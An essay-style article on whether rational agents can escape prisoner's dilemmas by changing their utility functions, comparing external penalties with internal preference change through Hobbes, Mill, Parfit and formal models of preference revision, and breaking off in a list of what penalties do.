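# Rational change of utility functions in social dilemmas

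## Social dilemmas, utility functions and the question

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In a depleted sea, for example, any one fishing crew gains by trying to catch more, but every crew loses when they all try. Groups usually deal with such cases by penalizing the selfish choice. Some philosophers and game theorists suggest instead that an agent who understood the dilemma could reason its way to a different utility function (roughly, a different valuation of the possible outcomes) and would then cooperate without a penalty. Whether reason could ever require, or even permit, such a change is disputed.

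### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two people with two options each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two of the academics the Rand Corporation recruited after the Second World War to think about military strategy, usually get the credit for discovering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the idea easier for an audience of Stanford psychologists to follow. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a deal for confessing. In the version Derek Parfit gives in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), each suspect gets ten years if both confess and two years if both keep silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve years.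 Confessing therefore saves a suspect two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had kept silent.

The encyclopedia entry also has a gentler story of the same shape. Two people, Bill and Rose, own one cap each, his blue and hers red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to keep the cap or give it away to the other. Say that each values the cap already in hand at 1, the other's cap at 5, both caps at 6 and no cap at 0. Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting. The possible results are these, with Bill's number first:

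| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Bill defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

We will call this the working matrix. The online essay *Solving the Prisoners’ Dilemma* uses the same numbers and presents the case for changing utility functions in its simplest form.

If Rose gives, Bill gets 5 for giving and 6 for keeping. If she keeps, he gets 0 for giving and 1 for keeping. Keeping is better for Bill by 1 whatever Rose does, so it strictly dominates giving. He can work this out from his own payoffs, without knowing what Rose wants or whether she is rational. Rose can reason the same way from hers. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by giving.

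A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player could gain by changing only his or her own move. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can gain by switching, going from 5 to 6. When only one player cooperates, that player can gain by switching, going from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, but it is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. This seems to be why Flood and Dresher cared about the game, which they took as a counterexample to the claim that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions.

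Uncertainty about the other player does not help. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If Bill cooperates with probability *p* and Rose with probability *q*, Bill's expected utility is

5*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 6(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q* − *p*.

The right-hand side shows that Bill gains up to 5 from Rose's cooperation and loses up to 1 from his own. He controls only *p*, so he does best by setting it to 0, whatever the value of *q*.

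The argument holds only if *q* stays the same whichever way Bill chooses, a condition Parfit stresses. When people meet repeatedly without knowing how many times, cooperating now may lead the other person to cooperate later, so defecting is no longer clearly better for oneself. By Parfit's definition, people in such a series do not face even one true Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks that true two-person cases are rare outside prisons and game theory, but that many-person cases are extremely common, because in a large crowd one person's choice hardly affects what most of the others do. Each commuter goes faster by car, but if all drive, each goes slower than if all took the bus. Each soldier is safer if he runs, but more die if all run than if none do. The most common kind of case involves public goods, which are benefits that reach even those who did not help to produce them. Each contributor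 gets back only a tiny share of the benefit he adds, and that share may not make up for what he gave. The story about caps is important because of these cases.

### Payoffs and utilities

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A payoff in a matrix is one of these numbers. If the function is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two lists, 3, 2, 1 and 7,326, 12.6, −1,000,000, which represent the same ranking of three things. A cardinal function also represents how much better one outcome is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to construct one in 1944. Expected utility requires a cardinal function because averaging ranks is meaningless. The dominance argument uses only the order of the payoffs, but describing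 a penalty as "worth 2" requires a cardinal function.

Years in prison and sums of money are material payoffs, and as *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, we cannot infer a person's utility function from them. Suppose the prison sentences are those in Parfit's example, but each suspect minds a year of the other's imprisonment half as much as a year of his own. If the other keeps silent, silence means two years each, which he counts as a loss of 3, while confession sets him free and gives the other twelve years, a loss of 6. If the other confesses, silence means a loss of 12, while confession means ten years each, a loss of 15. Silence now dominates, so these two suspects face no dilemma even though the prison sentences are the same.

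A dilemma in years or money, then, need not be a dilemma in utilities. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, holds that the preferences behind the payoffs of a game are total subjective comparative evaluations. Because they are total, any concern Bill has for Rose is already included in his numbers, and he still puts lone defection at 6. Pointing out that decent people care about one another therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma in the working matrix. It remains unless the numbers change or Bill stops acting on them in the usual way.

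This question largely disappears if utility is defined by behaviour, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. On his definition, an agent's utility is whatever its conduct suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. Many theorists still favour this reading, partly because it lets game theory apply to bees and firms as well as to people. It implies that anyone who cooperates has shown that the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that a "change of utility function" is only a redescription of changed conduct. Hausman replies that the matrix represents Bill as preferring the outcomes in which Rose cooperates to those in which she defects, yet Bill never gets to choose between these, so no choice of his could define the preference. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, goes further and argues that it is conceptually impossible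 for choices to define the payoffs of a game. Advocates of rational utility change need Hausman and Lehtinen to be right, because an agent can revise its utilities first and act on them afterwards only if the utilities are distinct from the act.

### Two ways to turn a 6 into a 4

The best-known way to alter a dilemma is Thomas Hobbes's. People who cannot trust one another's promises set up a government to punish whoever breaks them, and if the punishment is severe enough, breaking a promise costs more than keeping it. An army that shoots deserters relies on the same logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on game theory notes. In the exchange of caps, suppose that an official is certain to take something worth 2 from anyone who accepts a cap and keeps his or her own as well. The working matrix becomes:

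| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma* arrives at this table without an official. It starts by assuming that agents can change their own utility functions. A player tired of always ending at 1, 1 comes to see his own willingness to betray his partner as the cause, and he acquires a distaste for defecting on someone who cooperates. The other player does the same. The distaste lowers each player's payoff for defecting on a cooperator by 2, from 6 to 4. According to the essay, this can be called shame or conscience, but the change needs no emotional explanation.

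The official's fine and the distaste produce the same game on paper. Cooperating is now the better reply to cooperation, by 5 to 4, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Any figure above 1 would work as well as 2, since it would bring the 6 below the 5. The fine and the distaste also match if they apply to every defection rather than only to lone defectors. A fine of 2 would then also turn the 1s into −1s and make cooperation dominant, and a distaste for defecting as such would do the same. For any payoff table that a system of fines can produce, some set of tastes can produce the same table.

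The 4 comes about differently in the two cases. Let *u* be Bill's original utility function. With the official, Bill keeps *u*, but the outcome changes from "has both caps" to "has both caps and pays", to which *u* assigns 4. The distaste gives Bill a new function *v*, which assigns 4 to the unchanged outcome "has both caps", where *u* assigns 6. This second change is utility change in the strict sense, a change in how much an agent values fully described outcomes.

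The two cases differ in what Bill gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. With the official, he gives up nothing, because he can no longer get 6 without being punished. With the distaste, he gives up an outcome that was better by 1 under his original utilities, *u*. He has nothing to regret under *v*, but since he began with *u*, he needs a reason to change to *v*.

If the matrices are the same, can reflection replace the penalty? Reflection is attractive because two players who both have *v* can reach 5, 5, which is far better, even when judged by *u*, than the 1, 1 they would get if both kept *u*. But this is a benefit of having *v*, and it remains open whether a benefit of having a preference is a reason to form it, or whether a person could form it for such a reason. An official may also have effects that aren't shown in the matrices, such as giving Rose grounds to trust a stranger.

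### Sanctions, inner and outer

The contrast between the two routes is much older than game theory. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what motivates people to obey a moral standard and divided these motives into external and internal sanctions. The external ones include the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God. The internal one is a feeling, "a pain, more or less intense, attendant on violation of duty". This feeling is close to a distaste worth 2. The match is imperfect because Mill lists sympathy and affection for others among the external sanctions, while a modern theorist would count them as part of a person's utility function.

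Mill accepted that the inner sanction has no force for people who lack the moral feeling, and that only external sanctions influence them. He believed that people acquire moral feelings through education and early impressions, helped by external sanctions, and that a society can use these to train conscience in almost any direction, even an absurd one. His account offers little hope of acquiring a conscience by reasoning, since reflection mainly threatens moral feelings. Wholly artificial moral associations gradually give way when people analyse them. Mill expected regard for the general happiness to survive such analysis, but only because it rests on a natural desire for unity with others. A distaste that Bill had adopted purely for its usefulness would lack that support, so on Mill's account it should be fragile.

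Parfit brought the contrast to bear on social dilemmas directly. He distinguished political solutions, which change people's situation, from psychological ones, which change the people, and listed five ways in which a person might come to make the cooperative choice:

| What changes | How the person comes to cooperate | Does the dilemma remain? |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Defecting becomes impossible, as with inescapable taxes | No |
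| The situation | Rewards or penalties make cooperating better for him | No |
| The person | Some change in him makes cooperating better for him, and he cooperates only for that reason | No |
| The person | He becomes disposed to cooperate whether or not it is better for him, and because of this change it is not worse | No |
| The person | He becomes disposed to cooperate although it is still worse for him | Yes |

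The official who fines lone defectors belongs in the second row. The distaste is harder to place, because Parfit considers what is better *for* the person, while utility in Hausman's sense covers anything the person cares about. If keeping both caps would make Bill miserable, cooperating with Rose has become better for him, and the dilemma is gone. If he ranks that outcome lower but wouldn't be miserable, he may still be sacrificing his own interest, and he belongs in the last row. Parfit says that in cases of this kind the practical problem is solved but a theoretical one remains. The essay's remark that the change needs no emotional explanation is consistent with both readings.

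Parfit thought the most important psychological solutions were moral ones, since these might solve any dilemma: people might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride, sufficiently altruistic, or Kantians who do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. A reluctance to free-ride is very nearly the distaste in the altered matrix. Its weakness, as Parfit saw, is that it moves people only when they are assured that many others will do their share, and it cannot create that assurance by itself. The great advantage of moral solutions is that nobody has to enforce them, whereas no state can easily catch and fine everyone who walks past a stranger in need. But Parfit granted that situations are easier to change than people. He also observed that setting up a political solution is often itself a public good, so the penalty may never exist unless some people are already willing to do their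 share. He set aside the question of how moral motives first arise, since fortunately they already exist, but he thought theory could help strengthen them by explaining the dilemmas and their moral solutions.

That claim is more modest than the disputed one, that rational agents could reach cooperation by reasoning from their original utilities. Defenders of enforcement reply that they could not, and that something outside the agent has to lower the payoff of defecting. A rival group would leave the working matrix unchanged and revise the way of choosing, so that a rational agent may cooperate even where defecting yields more utility. The boldest answer is that rationality requires agents in some dilemmas to acquire new preferences, which would change the 6 in the matrix to a 4 without a fine.

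## New probabilities, new utilities, and proposed laws of change

People usually change their minds about what to do because they have learned something. But in the exchange of caps, nothing Bill learns about Rose can make him cooperate. If *q* is again the probability that she cooperates, cooperating is worth 5*q* to him and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1. A higher *q* raises the value of both acts by the same amount, so defecting is still worth 1 more.

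If a distaste for betraying a cooperator lowers the utility of lone defection from 6 to 4, defecting is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1, and cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 1/2. More generally, if the distaste lowers that utility by *d*, cooperating is better when *dq* exceeds 1. Bill would have to be about 91 per cent sure that Rose would cooperate before he cooperated with a distaste of 1.1, but only just over 20 per cent sure with a distaste of 5.

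Once the utilities have changed, beliefs begin to matter:

| Probability that Rose cooperates | Cooperating | Defecting, original utilities | Defecting, with a distaste of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

If Bill acquires the distaste while *q* is 0.4, he still defects. If he then hears that Rose has kept similar bargains, and *q* rises to 0.7, he cooperates. The second step is an expected-utility update, a change in the value of an act that comes only from new probabilities. Under his original utilities the news would have made no difference, so an onlooker who attributed his switch to the news alone would be mistaken.

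Some decision theorists leave the utilities alone and instead give up the assumption that *q* is the same whichever way Bill chooses.

### Derived wants and basic wants

In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone wants a hammer because she believes it will let her hang a picture. If she finds out that the wall is concrete, she stops wanting the hammer, but she wants the picture up as much as before. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023), a survey of the field, calls preferences like the one for the hammer derived. A preference is fundamental, or basic, if none of the agent's other preferences, together with her beliefs, grounds or justifies it.

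Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory makes this distinction. It assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, and derives the value of an act from both. In the exchange of caps, Rose's move is the state, and who ends up with which cap is the consequence. A new *q* changes what Bill's acts are worth to him, but his basic wants change only if one of the four numbers in his matrix changes.

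A want can be basic even if information changed it. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a sociable person who loses all interest in company after a letter brings news of a death. The letter caused the change, but it did not show that parties were a poor means to something else the person wanted, so the preference that changed was a basic one. Bill might likewise read an analysis of the prisoner's dilemma and come to dislike betrayal. Unless he learned from it that keeping both caps fails to get him something he already wanted, his utilities would have changed in the strict sense.

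Economists have often tried to explain behavior without assuming that basic tastes change. George Stigler and Gary Becker made the best-known attempt in 1977, arguing that basic tastes are stable and the same for everyone. On their account, a heroin user always wanted euphoria. Taking the drug increases the amount needed to produce the same euphoria later, and since the user still wants almost as much euphoria, the user takes more and more. Similarly, people who gave up shoulder pads always wanted social distinction, and stopped wearing them when they no longer provided it. Such explanations are attractive partly because they are simple and partly because they constrain the theorist, who could explain any behavior by assuming a new taste whenever behavior changed.

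Bill's distaste can be explained the same way. Perhaps he always wanted peace of mind and has just discovered that he would lose some of it by keeping both caps. The outcome is then "both caps and a bad conscience", to which his original utility function always assigned 4, and he has only corrected a mistake about what he would get. If every apparent utility change were of this kind, the rules for revising beliefs would be enough. But the correction is rational only if Bill really would feel bad, and he can't make himself feel bad by noticing that it would be convenient. This explanation therefore offers little to someone who hopes to reason his way out of a dilemma.

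The general strategy also faces objections. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if the drug left all the basic ones intact. Growing up and pregnancy may well change them too. The stable-taste model also isn't always simpler, since it needs a stock of "euphoria capital" and assumptions about demand. The philosopher Richard Bradley replied to Stigler and Becker that the changes in belief they need may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they avoid. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that an agent whose tastes never changed would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described alternatives, which is psychologically implausible.

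Some philosophers doubt that there are any basic wants, because even a taste for chocolate ice cream depends on beliefs about the circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that justifications must stop somewhere, because otherwise they would run in a circle or require infinitely many preferences, which no brain could store. In *Logic of change, change of logic*, van Ditmarsch, Hill and Majer (2009) called it controversial whether fundamental preferences change at all, and gave this as the main reason research on changing attitudes had concentrated on belief.

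The case for basic change seems to me the stronger one as far as drugs and growing up are concerned.

 It does not show that anyone changes a basic want for a reason, which is what escaping a dilemma by reflection would take.

### What conditioning does for beliefs

For beliefs there is a rule about changing for a reason. If Bill learns that A is true, and learns nothing else, his new probability for any proposition B should equal his old probability for B on the supposition that A:

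P′(B) = P(B | A).

Suppose Bill thinks Rose will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she has gift-wrapped her cap and 0.2 if she hasn't. When he sees the wrapped cap, he updates by Bayesian conditioning, and his probability that she will cooperate becomes 0.9.

Experience is often less clear than that. Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to cases in which it only shifts the probabilities of some set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true:

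P′(B) = Σᵢ P(B | Aᵢ) P′(Aᵢ).

Suppose Bill glimpses a parcel in bad light, and his probability that Rose has wrapped the cap rises from 0.2 to 0.7. His probability that she will cooperate then rises from 0.34 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. If his distaste is 2, this probability is now above the threshold of 1/2.

Both rules follow from the mathematics of probability if the conditional probabilities, such as the 0.9 and the 0.2, stay fixed while the rest changes. Bradley (2007) reviews the arguments for this condition, known as rigidity, in *The kinematics of belief and desire*. The most common is the Dutch book argument, which holds that someone committed to another policy of revision will accept a series of bets, each of which she considers fair, that together guarantee a loss. Other arguments appeal to symmetry or to keeping the new probabilities as close as possible to the old. The strength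 of all these arguments is disputed, and rigidity sometimes fails. Someone who learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it may change her beliefs in ways that the fact alone would not justify. Learning that a man will take the bus may suggest that he knows it is reliable, which lowers the probability that he will be late if he takes it. Bradley therefore follows Jeffrey in treating the rules as tools of judgement.

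Even so, conditioning sets a demanding standard for any law of rational utility change, meaning a general rule about which new utility function, if any, a rational agent should adopt. In conditioning, the agent's old beliefs and outside evidence together determine the new beliefs. It is hard to see what would serve as evidence for a basic want. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" for a measure of whatever motivates an agent, whether or not the motives are good. The textbook allows that someone in an abusive relationship ought to have different desires from those her partner has instilled in her. But the standard her desires fail to meet can't be maximizing expected utility, since she may be doing that perfectly well.

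### Carrying a change through

Bradley's own model extends conditioning to desires. It uses Jeffrey's decision theory, in which every proposition has a desirability, roughly how welcome the news of its truth would be. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. When experience changes the probabilities or desirabilities of the Aᵢ, the new desirability of any proposition X is

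D′(X) = Σᵢ [D(X and Aᵢ) + D′(Aᵢ) − D(Aᵢ)] P′(Aᵢ | X).

For each Aᵢ, one adds the change in Aᵢ's desirability to the old desirability of X and Aᵢ together, then averages these sums using the new probabilities as weights.

Bradley illustrates the effect of a new belief with an invitation to lunch. A friend will serve either take-away pizza, which the guest likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. Let lunch with pizza be worth 4, lunch with lasagne −6 and no invitation 0. If the two dishes are equally likely, an invitation is worth −1. Then the guest's wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, which makes pizza certain. The invitation is now worth 4, although his tastes in food haven't changed.

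The justification again depends on rigidity, this time of conditional preferences. Someone who prefers white wine to red on the supposition that there will be fish should keep that conditional preference after phoning the host to ask about the menu. Bradley proves that if an agent's conditional preferences stay fixed in this way and the agent's preferences are otherwise coherent, those preferences must change according to the formula.

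Although the 2007 paper sets changes of taste aside, the formula has room for them. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, writes out the case in which probabilities stay the same:

D′(X) = D(X) + Σᵢ [D′(Aᵢ) − D(Aᵢ)] P(Aᵢ | X).

Let the Aᵢ be the four outcomes of the working matrix, and suppose the desirability of lone defection falls by 2. If Bill defects, lone defection has probability *q*, so the value of defecting goes from 5*q* + 1 to 5*q* + 1 − 2*q*, or 3*q* + 1, just as in the altered matrix. (Bradley also adjusts all values by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison.) But if Bill had instead come to enjoy exploiting people, and had raised the 6 to an 8, the same formula would have made defecting worth 7*q* + 1. Grüne-Yanoff reports that Bradley has shown that any change from one pair of probability and desirability functions to another fits the formula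 for some choice of the Aᵢ, so the formula gives Bill no guidance about which change to make.

Sven Ove Hansson's model, which he adapted from a logic of belief revision, begins with something smaller, a change in a single comparison. Grüne-Yanoff explains it with three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't simply add this preference to the others, because her preferences would then go round in a circle. Three consistent rankings include the new preference:

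| New ranking, best first | Old comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to accept the new preference, restore consistency and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old ranking. The rule excludes the last option and leaves a tie between the other two. The diner can break the tie if her experience has made some preferences easier to give up than others, since she should give those up first.

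Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for staying close to the old ranking. Revising preferences takes effort, and some, such as those that come with addiction, are very hard to give up. Old preferences also preserve the results of past thinking, even when the person has forgotten that thinking. And people who kept changing their preferences for no reason could hardly make long-term plans.

Bill ranks both caps first, then Rose's cap alone, then his own, then none. If he comes to prefer Rose's cap alone to both, the rule requires him only to swap the top two, which gives the ranking in the altered matrix. But the ranking doesn't determine whether both caps are now worth 4 or 4.9 to him, and as we have seen, that difference decides whether he needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of Rose or more than about 91 per cent.

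Conservatism also bears on whether Bill should make the swap at all. On Grüne-Yanoff's version of the principle, an agent may keep a preference that is consistent with her others until her reasons against holding it are at least as good as her reasons for holding it. Bill's original ranking is consistent, so he may keep it unless the loss from mutual defection counts as a reason against preferring two caps to one, which is the point in dispute.

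Grüne-Yanoff uses the restaurants to make four criticisms of Bradley's model:

- It is unrealistic. A regular at a lunch spot with 23 dishes may change her mind about two of them, but the model has her begin by assigning new values across the whole menu.
- It leaves out an important mechanism, the way in which one reversed preference forces changes in others. Somebody has to work that out before the formula applies.
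- It ignores useful information that the agent's preferences already contain, such as how close each possible new ranking is to the old one, and which comparisons she has never made. A diner who never compared Afghan with Chinese food has one preference fewer to protect, yet the model represents her in the same way as a diner who did.
- Adding a measure of closeness to the model can produce misleading advice. If we count how many dishes get a new value, then dropping the best of four dishes to last place is a single change, though it reverses three comparisons. If we add up the sizes of the changes instead, and the values are evenly spaced, all three rankings in the table come out equally close to the original.

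These criticisms are strongest when only one comparison has changed. A distaste for betrayal also has a strength, which Bradley's model can use and Hansson's cannot. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the lack of degrees is a weakness of Hansson's model. Another weakness is that it has trouble with reasons that link one preference to another. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, for example, coming to like one less may be a good reason to like the other less, and the ranking that reverses everything could be the right one.

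### Learning from results

Neither model includes anything that changes utilities the way evidence changes probabilities. Two older proposals come closer, because in both, utilities change in response to the results of past choices.

Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, considers an agent who has to choose a policy again and again but finds it too difficult to keep revising her probabilities. Let *U*(θ) be the value she first gives to policy θ, and let *u*(ω | θ) be the utility of what actually happened, ω, under that policy. The updated value is

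*U*(θ | ω) ∝ *u*(ω | θ) + *U*(θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each policy gets credit for how well it would have done in the events that happened. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which gives the rule the same form as Bayes' theorem, where a new probability is proportional to the old one times the likelihood of the evidence.

Tesfatsion's example is a trader who orders a perishable good without knowing the demand. Suppose a loaf costs her 1 and sells for 3, and she initially values an order of 10 loaves at 20 and an order of 20 loaves at 19. She orders 10, and twenty customers come. She earns 20, but would have earned 40 with 20 loaves. Adding these profits to her initial values gives 40 and 59, so next time she orders 20. The method is reasonable if her orders don't influence demand and changing the order size costs little.

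The trader always wanted profit and only the value of her policies has changed, so despite the title this is a rule for derived wants. Tesfatsion allows tastes to shift from one period to the next, for instance through habit, but the agent has to supply them. In a repeated exchange of caps, the rule would make matters worse by adding 1 to defection's lead over cooperation each round. As long as Bill's moves don't influence Rose's, defecting would have earned him 1 more than cooperating in every round, whatever she did.

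The rule that Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published in 1984 does change a basic want. A factory manager divides a fixed number of labour hours between production and maintenance. She believes that putting *x* hours into production will yield an output of *bx* − *x*², and she re-estimates *b* each period from the output she sees. She doesn't know that thieves take a fixed amount, so she attributes the loss to a low *b* and assigns too few hours to production.

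Suppose that *b* is really 100 and the thieves take 800. The best choice is 50 hours, which leaves an output of 1,700. A manager who revises only her estimate of *b* can settle at 40 hours. She then thinks that *b* is 80 and predicts an output of 1,600, which is what she gets, so she has no evidence that she has made a mistake.

Cohen and Axelrod let her develop a liking for production work itself, worth *w* for every hour. Surprise, *S*, is the utility she got minus the utility she expected. After each period,

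new *w* = *w* + [(*x* − previous *x*) / *x*] × (*S* / *x*).

If she has raised her production hours, she comes to like production more when the result is better than expected and less when it is worse. She then chooses *x* = (*b* + *w*)/2, with her current estimate in place of *b*. Starting from 20 hours and no special liking for production, she ends with a *w* of about 6, works about 44 hours on production and gets an output of about 1,663. Her estimate of *b* is still wrong, but her new liking for production makes up for part of the error.

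The comparison counts only output. Counting her greater enjoyment of production would have made the result trivial. Bill's case for acquiring a distaste has the same structure, since he too would judge the new utility function by the old one. Strohmaier and Messerli say that the changing agent does better over an extensive range of parameters, though the advantage isn't universal.

Bill's situation is otherwise unlike the manager's. Her new taste is useful because she doesn't know about the thieves, and if she did, she would choose 50 hours without it. Bill already knows everything that matters. He expects Rose to defect, she does, and he gets the 1 that he predicted. He isn't surprised, and his conduct doesn't change from one round to the next, so a rule of this kind would never change his utilities.

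### Which change to make

Strohmaier and Messerli call models like Bradley's and Hansson's input-assimilation models, which take a change in some preference as given and work out how the others should adapt. They contrast these with models of the sources of change, which also cover whether a change happens. In 2023 they still considered models of fundamental preference change underdeveloped, though better than anything available to Stigler and Becker.

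One source of change is attention. In Dietrich and List's theory, an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her at the time, together with a fixed ranking of sets of properties. Bill may begin by noticing only how many caps he would have. Once he notices that keeping both would betray someone who trusted him, his preference may reverse, although the underlying ranking is the same. This is a believable account of how people come to see a dilemma differently, but Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that such a change is not truly fundamental, because the preferences derive from a ranking that never changes. They also see no principle of rationality that would require the ranking to stay fixed. And paying attention to loyalty won't help Bill if his fixed ranking puts two caps above it.

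Their own proposal concerns how firmly people hold their preferences. For example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both have the same experience of a patient's death, which inclines them towards physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to his preference is 6 and Paris's is 8, so he switches to physics and she stays in medicine. Commitment differs from strength of desire: most people would do little to have $1,010 in the bank rather than $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

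In general, the agent looks for the consistent ranking that fits the experience and requires giving up the least total commitment. She adopts it only if the intensity of the experience at least equals that total. Strohmaier and Messerli intend this partly as a standard of rationality, since nobody could finish a degree if every paper cut made her reconsider it. They admit that measuring intensity and commitment on one scale would be very difficult and that the model needs empirical work.

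This rule does cover the first change, and Bill could satisfy it. Suppose a long run of mutual defection leaves him preferring Rose's cap alone to both caps with an intensity of 7, and his commitment to the old preference is 6. The rule then lets him change. But the same experience might have left him wanting to see Rose lose, with the same intensity and against an equally weak commitment, and the rule would have allowed that change too. The rule guards against changing too easily but doesn't test whether the new preference is better than the old one.

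A law requiring Bill to acquire the distaste would need such a test, and coherence alone would not be enough, because his original utilities are coherent. One candidate, from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, is whether having different preferences would better satisfy his present ones. A fine needs no such test, since Bill can respond to it with the utilities he already has.

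## The case that outside enforcement is needed

Defenders of enforcement favor the fine partly because it is convenient, but also because they think self-interested people have no other way out of a social dilemma, since whatever they promise, keeping the extra cap is still worth more to them when the time comes.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Nobody's own strength can therefore keep them safe. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, follows a common reading of this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means giving up one's right to use force. Each person would most like to keep that right while the other gives it up, and ranks peace second, the war of all against all third, and disarming alone last. Promises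 don't help, because a promise doesn't change what anyone gains by staying armed.

In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes argues that promises of mutual trust are void as long as either side has reason to fear that the other won't keep its word. He says no one can act unjustly until some power compels everyone equally to keep their promises, through "the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them.

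Hobbes's Foole says there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that people make covenants and doesn't mind if others call it unjust to break them. He asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it, especially when he gains so much that he no longer has to fear anyone, as when a man takes a kingdom by treachery.

Hobbes's answer covers cases in which the other party has already performed, or in which there is a power to make people perform. Suppose Rose has already handed over her cap. Hobbes would tell Bill that an act likely to destroy him isn't reasonable just because it might turn out well by luck. He would also say that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so others will accept him only by mistake, and he can't count on their mistakes.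 Hobbes thinks rebellion is unreasonable too, because rebels can't reasonably expect to win, and if they do win, they teach others to overthrow them in the same way.

Hobbes's reply is strong against open or habitual cheating but weak against a single theft that almost nobody could discover. Keeping both caps gains Bill 1 today. If others find out and stop cooperating with him, he gets 1 instead of 5 in every later exchange, a loss of 4 each time. With one later exchange, cheating benefits him on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1/4, and with ten, only if it is below 1/40. A careful Foole could therefore accept everything Hobbes says and wait for a chance to steal with almost no risk of exposure.

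The reply also does not cover the working matrix, in which Bill and Rose each choose without knowing what the other has done. Hobbes thinks they have no valid covenant to keep if nobody enforces their promises. He believes some people keep their word out of "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage", but he thinks this quality is rare. He distinguishes these people from those who behave well out of fear, and his commonwealth has to work for both.

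### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that an official fines every defection, whatever the other player did. Let *f* be the size of the fine in units of utility, and let *d* now stand for the probability that a defector has to pay it. Bill's expected payoffs are:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 5 | 0 |
| **Bill defects** | 6 − *df* | 1 − *df* |

If Rose cooperates, cooperating is better for Bill when 5 > 6 − *df*. If she defects, it is better when 0 > 1 − *df*. Both conditions come to the same thing:

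*df* > 1.

If defecting gains a player 1, a fine that is certain only has to exceed 1 to deter it. If officials catch one defector in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, and if they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 100. Hobbes compares the punishment with the gain but leaves out the chance of escape, so his condition is sufficient only when punishment is certain.

Enforcement is harder still when officials make mistakes. If they also fine cooperators with probability *e*, a cooperator pays *ef* on average, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*)*f* > 1. When *d* is 0.5, the fine must be more than 2 if officials never fine cooperators, and more than 5 if they fine three in ten.

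Once the fine for defecting is large enough, Bill cooperates whatever he expects Rose to do. When he had only a distaste for betraying a cooperator, his choice depended on whether he expected her to cooperate. If everyone responds to the fine as Bill does, nobody pays it, but someone still has to watch for defection.

### What a penalty does

Anyone who wants to replace the fine with an inner change should ask whether the change would do the same work. The fine does four things:

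- It changes incentives. Cooperating becomes the better choice by the utilities people already have.
- It assures each person that the others face the same incentives. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, quotes an American tax commissioner on why the share of the public that thought it acceptable to cheat on taxes had risen from 11 to 17 per cent in five years. People who comply see others cheating, and "over time, they feel like chumps".
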